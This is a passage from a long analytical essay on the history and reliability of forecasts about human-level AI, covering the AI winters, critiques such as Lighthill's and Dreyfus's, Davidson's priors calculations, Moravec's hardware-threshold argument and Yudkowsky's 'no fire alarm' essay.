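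These answers are more cautious than the famous quotations. AI Impacts (2015) found that all six public forecasts from before 1980 in one large collection were shorter than the collection's median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would be about 1.6% (one half to the sixth power). But Michie's respondents were not unusually optimistic. Their median answer of fifty years is the third most distant of eleven surveys in AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, which counts 63 respondents instead of 67. That median is rough because the survey apparently offered no choice between 20 and 50 years.

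The survey is only a partial defence of the field. No such machine had appeared by 2022, so about six in ten respondents predicted it too early. Michie also asked his question after several years of disappointment, and his results don't show what the same people would have said in 1960.

### What ended the optimism

Machine translation was the first part of the field to lose its funding. The US government agencies that paid for it set up an advisory committee, ALPAC, with Pierce as chairman. Pierce (1965) defined machine translation as producing useful text without a human translator or editor. The committee found that nobody had machine-translated general scientific text by that standard, and that no such translation was "in immediate prospect". As evidence, it cited the leading project, at Georgetown University, which still could not produce such a translation after eight years of work.

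The final report, ALPAC (1966), recommended research on language and better tools for human translators, but most people took away a harsher message. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years and that the public concluded machine translation was hopeless. The committee was right about the near future, but it hadn't shown that the problem was insoluble.

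Britain's Science Research Council commissioned a survey of AI from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no background in the field. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and concluded that no part of AI had produced "the major impact that was then promised" (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The *Lighthill Report*, published with responses from other scientists, credited the field with some respectable work in automation and in the study of the brain, but was much harsher about general-purpose robots, which were supposed to connect the two. British universities and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

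Lighthill's main technical explanation was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities grows very rapidly as a problem gets larger. Suppose a program plans a robot's actions by trying every sequence, and the robot has ten possible actions at each step. The program must check 1,000 sequences for a three-step plan and a trillion for a twelve-step plan. A computer a thousand times faster would let it plan only three steps further ahead. Researchers had tested their programs on a few coloured blocks on a table, where plans were short, and the same methods broke down on anything resembling the real world.

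Programs did work when people gave them a large amount of knowledge about one narrow subject, so that they could ignore most of the possibilities. Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. He regarded this as a serious setback for the original ambition, because the intelligence came mostly from people and did not transfer to other subjects.

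McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. This correction is fair, but it does little to defend the optimists, because if they knew about the problem, they had been assuming they would soon find a way round it. McCarthy admitted that the inventors of two general problem-solving schemes had published predictions with dates and that "regrettably they were mistaken". He also complained that many researchers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how, which he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. Readers of such a paper could not judge whether the method would work on a harder problem.

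Lighthill made bad forecasts too. He thought computer recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach" and that the prospects for commercially useful machine translation were poor. Phones now routinely do both. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he also expected researchers to abandon his robot-building category within 25 years. He judged the methods of 1972 well but wrongly assumed that nobody would find better ones.

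Two other causes had little to do with broken promises. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent less on AI from about 1973, partly because Congress now required it to fund work with a direct military purpose. In 1969, Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks could not do certain things. Funding for neural networks fell almost to nothing, even though the proofs did not cover the more complex networks that today's AI is based on. The size of a funding cut is therefore an unreliable measure of how badly an idea has failed.

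### What Dreyfus got right

Eight years before Lighthill, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the field's methods in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation. He observed that AI projects tended to succeed quickly on a simple task and then stall. He thought they stalled because programs that followed explicit rules lacked abilities people use to solve problems. People notice what matters in a situation without working through every option, and they use context to make sense of something ambiguous. Dreyfus did not expect more rules to give programs these abilities.

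Histories of AI disagree about the quality of this critique, and some dismiss Dreyfus as badly informed. Muehlhauser expected to agree with the dismissive ones until he read Dreyfus's report. He now thinks Dreyfus was largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. He counts *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) among the sources that also find Dreyfus right on many points. AI researchers rarely replied to Dreyfus, and often misrepresented his arguments when they did.

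Dreyfus overreached by writing that various things were impossible for a "digital computer", though he makes clear elsewhere in his report that he meant one programmed with the rule-based methods of the day. The distinction mattered because modern neural networks run on digital computers but learn from examples instead of following written rules. Shannon had been more careful four years earlier, when he said that progress might need a different design. Both men saw that the existing approach was in trouble, but a reader who took Dreyfus literally would have ruled out the approach that later worked.

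An outsider in the 1960s would also have had trouble telling a good sceptic from a bad one. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube published a book against AI that relied heavily on a theorem in mathematical logic. Taube seemed to argue that machines could not learn, yet he acknowledged programs that had learned to play games. Muehlhauser stopped reading after four chapters. He guesses that if he had studied the question for less than 15 hours at the time, he might well have believed Simon and Minsky, and that after more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He says he can't be sure, because he already knows what happened.

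### Expert systems and the second winter

The next boom was in expert systems, which grew out of the approach that Lighthill had found to work. These programs apply specialists' knowledge, usually written as if-then rules, to a narrow task. The first commercial success was R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to check that customers' computer orders included parts that worked together. R1's estimated savings for Digital had reached $40 million a year by 1986. Two years later the chemical company DuPont was using 100 expert systems, which cut its costs by roughly $10 million a year, and was developing 500 more. During the 1980s, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars a year to billions.

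In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build "intelligent computers". American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and the British government restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report.

Most of these investors hoped for useful products and had not been promised a human-level machine. Daniel Crevier, who later wrote a history of AI, recalled reading at the time that broad AI might still be many years away but that programs for narrow tasks were close. A 1982 article in Fortune magazine opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but most of it was about how hard even simple programs were to build. Two years later the magazine reported that Minsky and Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, thought the new systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques that had become practical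 because computers were cheaper. The Fifth Generation project is the best evidence on the other side, since its stated aim was more ambitious. Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed but leans towards thinking this boom was about narrow products.

In 1984, at the height of the boom, AI researchers held a panel discussion about what might go wrong. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. The chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case in which, within five years, the Pentagon's self-driving vehicles failed, Japan gave up, every start-up went bankrupt and funding dried up. He said some people called this the "AI Winter".

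McDermott thought neither this scenario "nor even a milder version of it" very likely, although people now remember the panel as a prophecy. He raised it so that researchers would discipline themselves and educate the public. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected government funding to hold steady or increase. When an audience member reminded him that DARPA had cut back its speech recognition research in the 1970s, he put the chances of that happening again at "nil". John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University argued that customers with inflated expectations would become better informed and not withdraw their money.

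Schank was the gloomiest. He said a colleague had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much, and he had answered that he could keep all his promises within ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." He worried that large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people with little training, and that the companies' executives would turn against the field when the groups disappointed them. He also pointed out that someone had to enter huge amounts of knowledge by hand unless a program could learn it.

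R1 already appeared to be an exception. When someone asked for examples of other successful systems, John McDermott named several but could not say how much money they saved or how regularly companies used the ones built outside Digital.

The collapse came within a few years. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *AI winter*, the market for Lisp machines (computers designed for AI programming) ended in 1987. The Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI in 1988, four years after Ohlander's reassurances. Expert systems declined until about 1993, and Japan quietly dropped the Fifth Generation project's original goals during the 1990s.

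This was a failure of forecasting, but a different kind from Simon's. The narrow products existed, and some saved money, but companies and governments had overestimated how many more would succeed and how cheaply people could build them. A sceptic can fairly count the 1980s as a second case of excessive hype about AI, but not as a second failed promise of human-level machines.

### What the winters did to the profession

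The failures made researchers wary of discussing human-level AI at all. Crevier reports that by the late 1970s older researchers had realised how badly wrong their schedules had been, and some of them later warned younger colleagues against overclaiming. Hutchins recalls that an interest in machine translation had become "almost shameful". Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been on the border of respectability, and therefore "on the border of crackpottery".

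As a result, very few forecasts from the next two decades can be scored. Contractors who searched for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended the trend in computing power until it reached an estimate of the human brain's power, and they had little to do with expert systems. Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on the question between 1972 and 2005.

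The three published forecasts leave out opinions that researchers kept private. Lighthill mentioned letters from "able and respected scientists" who thought in 1972 that a general intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Those views were at least as optimistic as Good's. Other researchers may have thought that human-level AI was a century away and seen no point in saying so. We therefore have very little evidence of what researchers in the 1970s and 1980s expected, beyond what they were willing to publish.

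### Whether AI is always twenty years away

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Such a forecast would suit a researcher because it is near enough to attract funding but distant enough to be forgotten before it fails. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this idea on 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those dates to a single year, usually the midpoint if the prediction was a range.

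Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert forecasts put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 forecasts by non-experts. This was the most common range, but they called the result only "weak evidence" of a preference for it. Only 34 of the 95 forecasts fell in the range, so the claim that AI is "always twenty years away" is an exaggeration. They also tested and rejected a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from their own deaths. Only 12 of 55 forecasts came within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

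Their more damaging finding, that experts and non-experts gave almost identical forecasts, was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet, and both men agree. The column recorded how a person had arrived at a forecast, but they took it to show whether the person was an expert. Five people, including Good and Moravec, were counted as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong sorted the forecasts again by profession, 54% of those from people working specifically on AGI were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. There were few forecasts, but they suggest that the people most committed to building human-level AI were the most likely to expect it soon.

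Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that 15 forecasts that had already failed were spread out much like the whole collection, and suspected that newer forecasts had the same faults. AI Impacts found a problem with this reasoning. Suppose that in 1990 thirty people forecast when human-level AI would arrive, with ten saying in 10 years, ten in 20 and ten in 30. By 2015 the first twenty forecasts would have failed, but the last ten, for 2020, could not yet be tested. The failed forecasts would average 15 years, and the whole group 20. A list of failed forecasts therefore makes people look more optimistic than they were. If such a list resembles a mixture of old and new forecasts, as it did here, the new ones must differ from the old.

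The way the forecasts were collected is a deeper problem. Muehlhauser sorted an edited version of the collection, with 65 forecasts, and found that 46 came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel held in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who built the collection were working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and one of those futurists had helped to found the website that published most of the interviews. People with other contacts might have produced a different set. Muehlhauser's own reading turned up several suitable forecasts that the contractors had missed.

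Armstrong's method also gave some sources too much weight and others too little. He used only the median from sources that reported many experts' views, so a survey of dozens of people counted for no more than one magazine article. One entry was listed under Darrach, who wrote the unreliable article in Life. The method could also leave out sceptical forecasts altogether. AI Impacts (2015) gives the example of a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor over whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029 (that is, converse so well that judges took it for a person). The collection included Kurzweil's "yes" but left out Kapor's "no".

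Even careful readers can disagree about what a vague forecast means. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median predicted date for human-level AI ranges from 2030 to 2037, depending on how the reader interprets the forecasts. The dataset can refute the claim that everyone predicts human-level AI in twenty years. It cannot show what AI researchers as a whole believed, and Muehlhauser advises against drawing strong conclusions from its patterns.

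### Checking an old forecast

Lists of failed AI predictions are easy to find online, and a reader can check most entries in about an hour. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* is a typical entry. It quotes the sentence about "any work a man can do", calls the forecast incorrect, and adds that the second AI winter was under way by 1985. The verdict is right, but the entry has three problems.

1. **The quotation has lost its context.** The passage on comparative advantage is missing, so Simon seems to have predicted that nobody would have a job. He actually described the jobs that people would keep.
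2. **The date of the forecast is wrong.** AGIRecord gives 1965 and cites a later book, but Simon had published the sentence in 1960. Five years make a large difference to a twenty-year forecast.
3. **The history around it is wrong.** In 1985 expert systems were booming. The Lisp machine market did not collapse until 1987.

Dates need particular care because historians disagree about when AI's downturns happened. Some say the first AI winter began around 1973, with DARPA's cuts and Lighthill's report. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook dates the "dose of reality" from 1966, the year of the ALPAC report. Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field at the time, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and thought overall funding had held up. The computer designer Danny Hillis found MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" when he visited in 1974, after the winter had supposedly begun. These accounts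 don't necessarily conflict, because each describes a different country, laboratory or source of money. But a writer who wants to show that a hopeful forecast came just before a crash can choose whichever date fits.

The names in the story need checking too. The Wikipedia article that dates the second collapse also says that Schank and Minsky gave the warning at the 1984 panel. Schank was on the panel, but Minsky does not appear as a speaker in the transcript. Another panellist, the science journalist Mitch Waldrop, mentioned meeting Minsky at a different event that week. The mistake is harmless, but it is another example of a story being credited to someone famous. Most of the forecasts that people use to judge the field come from famous people, while hardly any of the 67 computer scientists who answered Michie's survey are quoted today.

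## Work out how much a slow past should count

The record of broken promises supports two arguments against worrying about AI, which people often treat as one. The first is that AI researchers predicted human-level machines and were wrong, so nobody should believe such predictions now. The second is that people have tried to build such machines since 1956 without success, so the task must be very hard.

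If someone says "soon" whatever the evidence, the word carries no information, and a listener should go back to what they would have believed without it rather than believe the opposite. A steady bias is more useful, because a listener can correct for it. Simon and Newell gave a computer ten years to become world chess champion, and it took forty. Multiplying all AI forecasts by four on that basis, so that "five years" becomes twenty, would rest on a single forecast. Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, so the failed promises of human-level machines come largely from one generation. Today's forecasters have their own records, which are a better guide to how far to trust them.

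The argument about the task doesn't depend on anybody's judgement or honesty, and a reader can put numbers on it.

### What seventy failed years do to the odds

Suppose that, before any work begins, someone gives the first year of effort a chance p of producing AGI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) worked out how that person's view should change as years pass without success. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

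The rule is easiest to understand if p stands for imaginary experience. A person who starts with p = 1/300 reasons as though they had already watched 300 years of similar work and seen one success. After n real years of failure, they have watched 300 + n years and still seen only one success. In general, the chance of success in the next year is

1/(n + 1/p).

To find the chance over several years, multiply together the chances of failing in each of them and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, and the chance of success within the next m years is

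m/(n + 1/p + m − 1).

AI research turned 70 in 2026, so n = 70. For the next ten years, m = 10.

| Chance given to the first year (p) | Ten-year chance in 1956 | Ten-year chance in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The slow past refutes the early optimists but should barely change a moderate's forecast. Someone who gave AGI an even chance of arriving in the first year of research was in effect 91% sure it would arrive by 1966, so seventy years of failure should have cut their confidence drastically. Someone who put the first-year chance at 1 in 300 thought the work would probably take about three centuries, so seventy years without AGI hardly surprised them.

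It also follows that a sceptic cannot justify a tiny probability of AGI by pointing only to past failures. Davidson concluded that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. That expectation may be right, but the sceptic needs other reasons for it.

The top row of the table is Laplace's rule of succession, which Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It suits someone who knows nothing about the subject. Davidson rejected it for AGI because people already know that very ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year.

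People can reasonably disagree about how fast to learn from failure. Under the rule above, fifty failed years lower the annual chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 150. Counting each failure as ten would lower it to 1 in 600, and counting each as a tenth of a failure would lower it only to 1 in 105. Davidson found the drop to 1 in 600 much too large and the drop to 1 in 105 much too small, but he based this only on intuition.

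A more basic objection is that the rule makes 1956 the most likely year for success, which is absurd. Davidson tested versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements, so that early success is almost impossible. When he used a starting chance of 1 in 300 and held the chance of success in the first century fixed, his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. The effect is small because the calculation includes no information about how many achievements remain. A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model on the website LessWrong, called the approach "useless", arguing that a "first trial" of AGI is not a clear enough event to have a probability.

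That criticism is too strong if the aim is only to see how much the failures should matter. Davidson designed the method for an imaginary person who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards learned only how much effort AI was receiving and whether AGI existed yet. The method gives a starting point, and a reader still needs to add everything else people have learned about AI since.

The seventy failures were also failures to build AGI, so they don't all count against other dangerous capabilities. Nobody in the 1960s was trying to build a program that could break into a company's network unaided. The count for that ability should start with the first serious attempts, so it includes far fewer failures.

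### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a poor measure of an attempt. AI had few researchers and small computers for most of its history, so a year in the 1970s represents much less work than a year in the 2020s. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation with two other measures: a 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers had done, and a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system to date.

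His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted computing power. The research estimate is higher than the calendar one because AI research was growing unusually fast. The number of AI papers had risen by about 11% a year, while American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3%, so AI researchers were making more attempts each year than researchers in a typical field. Computing power was growing faster still. By his figures, the power used for the largest system had increased tenfold about 18 times between 1956 and 2020, and would do so another three to six times by 2036.

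Changing the unit adds an assumption about what drives progress. Someone who thinks AI has enough computing power but too few ideas has no reason to accept the 15%. Davidson gave each unit equal initial weight, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and ended with 8% overall. Other settings he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

He also calculated how the answer would change if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, which is what happened. His central estimate for 2036 then falls from 8.0% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years remain. A sceptic could quote the lower number today, but it leaves out what AI systems had learned to do in the meantime.

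### A task that was impossible until recently

The calculations so far have assumed that success was possible all along, but it may not have been. We can compare three hypotheses about AGI, each with a one-in-three chance at the start: it is easy, with a 5% chance of success a year; it is hard, with a 0.3% chance a year; or it was impossible until computing power recently passed some threshold.

| Hypothesis | Probability of 70 years without success | Chance that the hypothesis is true, after 70 years |
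|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 multiplied by itself 70 times, or 0.03 | 1.5% |
| Hard | 0.997 multiplied by itself 70 times, or 0.81 | 44% |
| Impossible until a recent threshold | 1 | 54% |

Each figure in the last column is that row's probability divided by the total of all three, about 1.84. The failures nearly eliminate the easy hypothesis, but the hypothesis they support most is compatible with AGI arriving soon. Sceptics who cite the slow past usually consider only the first two rows.

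Past failures to build AGI make the threshold hypothesis more probable, because failure was certain if that hypothesis is true. But failure was also certain if AGI is impossible until computing power passes a threshold that is still decades away, or if it is impossible for ever. The failures therefore can't distinguish between these hypotheses. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, is exactly 1 for any two of them.

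Together, the three hypotheses give AGI a 24% chance within ten years if the annual chance under the recent-threshold hypothesis is now 5%, and a 3.5% chance if it is only 0.3%. Adding a fourth hypothesis, that the threshold is still more than ten years off, and starting with equal odds on all four lowers the 24% to 15%. The equal odds are also only a convenience. A reader who began with 10% on a recent threshold and split the rest between easy and hard would now have 21% on a recent threshold instead of 54%.

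The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had gone unproved since 1859. Williams reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic proved it with the company's AI model, Claude. According to figures that Davidson took from AI Impacts, a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. If that is the starting chance, the formula lowers it to 1 in 336 after 166 years of failure. One success at long odds does not refute the formula, but anyone who only counted the failed years would have missed that mathematicians had a new tool.

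### Moravec's case that early computers were too small

The threshold hypothesis deserves substantial probability only if independent evidence supports it. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known argument for it. In a 1976 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he observed that human-level performance in most areas seemed "as elusive as ever" after thirty years of computers. He thought this was because the machines were far too weak.

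Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, to estimate the shortfall in computing power. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which suggests that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS.

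Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second). Researchers in the 1950s had shared a few of the largest machines in the world. As budgets shrank and the number of research groups grew, they moved to cheaper, less powerful machines, which offset the gains in speed. On this account, those thirty years were not a series of failed attempts at AI, because nobody had a machine on which an attempt could have worked.

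Moravec's evidence was that abilities appeared when computers became powerful enough for them. Programs that could read most printed text arrived at the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces followed at 100 MIPS. Chess was close to a natural experiment, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, giving them computing power that the rest of AI lacked. Chess programs improved steadily from 1956 until Deep Blue's victory in 1997, through both AI winters.

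In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) found two weaknesses. He asked whether progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one. If it depended on the typical one, a funder could speed up AI by sacking most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depended on the best one, Moravec had to show that no AI researcher had a powerful machine before 1990, and some had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors. Moravec replied that he had tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine in 1992 and never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, while his desktop computer gave 20. He admitted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power.

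Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. Progress in chess, vision and speech had followed computing power, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on it. These researchers chose problems where they thought they lacked knowledge rather than computing power, and evidence from chess does not show that faster machines would have helped them. Moravec answered that they had misjudged their own problems, because most human intelligence is unconscious and needs a great deal of computation, but in 1998 this was a conjecture.

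Later experience has favoured Moravec on this point. New Savanna (2026) quotes the computer-vision researcher Samuel Albanie, who spent months at Oxford designing structures for neural networks. In early 2021 a simple system that used vastly more computing power beat them, and Albanie walked round a park "in shock". Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report, a forecast from the early 2020s, also compared computing power with that of the brain. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) credits it with predicting the current boom, but says that its central estimate, AGI in the 2050s, is no longer plausible. If so, a forecast of the kind Moravec pioneered put AGI too late.

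Better programs mattered too. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described experiments with old and new chess software. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the computing power the winner used. With modern hardware and the old software, the saving would have been more than a thousandfold. Hardware looks more important by that measure, but software looks more important if the goal is to reach the standard of 2015, because no practical amount of hardware would bring the old software up to it.

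### Whether the threshold was fitted afterwards

Moravec first set out the threshold argument in full in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, dated 12 May 1976, decades before the current boom. That date rules out the simplest version of the suspicion that people invented the threshold to excuse the failures. Moravec's supervisor, John McCarthy, rejected the argument within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that existing ideas would be adequate even with a billion times the power, and thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. Both men made their opposing claims in advance, and Moravec's looks better today.

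In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) candidly describes how his estimates changed. He put the brain at a trillion operations a second in 1974, ten trillion in the mid-1980s and a hundred trillion in the 1990s. His dates also slipped, as Good's did. He first thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach the goal in about ten years, and by the end of the 1970s he was suggesting a supercomputer in about twenty.

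Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the charge explicitly. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with an imaginary Moravec who announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive in about 2010. In the comments, Yudkowsky suggested that the real Moravec may have updated a wrong argument in 1998, after ten more years had passed. Christiano called this uncharitable and quoted the 1988 book, in which Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to be powerful enough before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. Christiano's argument is stronger, because the early dates depended on huge spending that never happened. From the mid-1980s onwards, Moravec's date for a cheap machine stayed in the 2020s or at about 2030, even though his estimate of the brain's computing power grew tenfold.

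Other people's estimates vary far more than Moravec's did. Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* reports that Minsky thought an ordinary computer of the time, which the institute rated at about 10^11 operations a second, was powerful enough. In the 1998 commentary, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg suggested a way of counting signals in the brain that gives 10^16. The second figure is 100,000 times the first, a gap that would take about 17 years to close at the pace Moravec saw in the late 1990s, when computers doubled in power every year.

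That range is so wide that almost anyone can claim the threshold was passed just before whatever success they want to explain. Passing it also doesn't produce AGI by itself. Several supercomputers had exceeded Moravec's 1980s estimate by the early 2000s, and none of them thought like a person. He regarded the power as necessary and expected the programs to follow once researchers could afford to experiment. The evidence supports giving the threshold hypothesis substantial odds and counting the years before about 2000 for little. It doesn't establish the annual chance of success since then, on which the ten-year forecast depends heavily.

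### Choosing a reference class

The results of these calculations depend mostly on the starting odds, which have to come from outside AI's own record of failure. Forecasters usually take them from a reference class, a set of past cases they compare with the new one, and the two sides tend to choose different classes.

Sceptics often choose past AI hype as their reference class. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias' *An AI New Timer* argued that AI enthusiasts had overestimated progress so consistently that everyone should be "extremely skeptical" of a sudden jump. This class is small, because there have been only two earlier booms, and the second was mostly about narrow products. It also consists of episodes of excitement rather than attempts to build something. Past hype can show that excitement is poor evidence, but excitement would look much the same whether or not the machines behind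 it worked.

A broader choice is technologies that transformed the world. Williams calls the resulting attitude "default scepticism", the view that crazy things rarely happen, so extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. How rare such events look depends on how one counts. Davidson considered the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since about 5000 BC. If every year since then counts as an equal failure, a starting chance of 1 in 100 gives a 0.22% chance of AGI by 2036. But the ancient world changed slowly, and when Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the chance rose about twentyfold, to between 4% and 5%.

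Davidson thought the most relevant class was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, so AI's 70 years are not unusual even among projects that succeeded. The list is biased because it contains only successes, and he tried to allow for that in choosing a starting chance of 1 in 300. He thought a starting chance below 1 in 3,000 or above 1 in 50 would be hard to defend. In 2026 those two limits give ten-year chances of 0.3% and 8%.

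People who are concerned often prefer a stranger comparison, the arrival of a more capable species. Humans took control of the planet from stronger and faster animals, and nothing like that had happened before in the history of life. According to another passage in the Overcoming Bias discussion, observers who had never seen a human would have expected evolution to carry on as before. If they had relied on the rule that crazy things never happen, they would have missed the change that mattered most.

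This comparison is almost useless for predicting timing. It rests on one clear case, and one event in billions of years gives no sensible annual rate for a technology that thousands of people are trying to build. It is mainly relevant to how dangerous a more capable machine might be.

Nobody can prove that one class is correct, but a reader can check how much the choice matters. Davidson listed several classes, worked out the starting chance each one suggests, and weighted them by how closely they resemble the case at hand. He considered all his arguments of this kind "fairly weak" and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. None of his classes makes AGI within ten years likely, or so improbable that later evidence could not overturn the estimate.

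### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

A sceptic might accept all this and still say that experts would notice if AGI were close. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that they would not, or at least that they would never agree about it in time.

The title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which a room filled with smoke while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. When two actors in the room pretended not to care, students reacted 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people stay put more because they fear looking foolish than because they doubt the smoke is dangerous. A fire alarm helps because everyone learns at the same moment that leaving is acceptable. He predicted that AI would produce many warning signs but nothing that works like a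 fire alarm, since people could always explain away an impressive result as easier than it looked.

He used cases from the history of technology to show that experts can miss what is coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine".

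The cases are weaker than they look. Wright told the story himself in a speech in 1908, when it made his success more striking. Fermi's 90% confidence left a 10% chance that he was wrong, and events with a 10% chance happen quite often. Rutherford spoke nine years before the first reactor and five years before anyone discovered nuclear fission, so the means of releasing atomic energy did not yet exist. People often add that the physicist Leo Szilard, whom Yudkowsky's essay doesn't mention, read about Rutherford's speech and thought of the chain reaction soon afterwards. His part in the story suggests that an expert could foresee more than Rutherford did.

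The main objection is that such cases are chosen with hindsight. People remember the expert who said "fifty years" just before a breakthrough and forget the many who said it and were right. A reader in MetaFilter's 2017 discussion of the essay complained that AI had shown the opposite pattern, because it had been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this, conceding that people also called flight decades away when it really was decades away. He argued that the two situations feel the same to the people in them.

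That claim needs more support than a list of surprises. Suppose we give a technology a 20% chance of being less than five years away, then learn that leading experts call it distant. If experts say this about 90% of distant technologies but only 20% of close ones, their opinion is strong evidence and lowers the chance to about 5%. If they instead say it about 80% of close ones, their opinion is very weak evidence and lowers the chance only to about 18%. Wright, Fermi and Rutherford show that experts sometimes call close technologies distant. To find out whether they do so nearer 20% or 80% of the time, somebody would have to collect expert opinions on many technologies before anyone knew the outcome. Davidson suggested a similar test, using the inventions that people in 1920 expected to matter, but left it for future research.

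Researchers who say AGI is far off often mention how hard their work is, but Yudkowsky argues that they are describing the difficulty of working with this year's tools. In 2017 he guessed, after asking other people on Twitter, that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field had barely managed five years earlier. Nobody pays experts to do what has become easy, so work at the frontier always feels hard, and that feeling can't show how far off AGI is.

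A reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the winning one. If the remaining obstacles to AGI fall this way, a forecaster could reasonably keep saying "about twenty years" until AGI arrives. But research, unlike a die, usually shows signs of progress. Another commenter, who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, objected that seeing no sign of it is still evidence, though weak, that it is not there.

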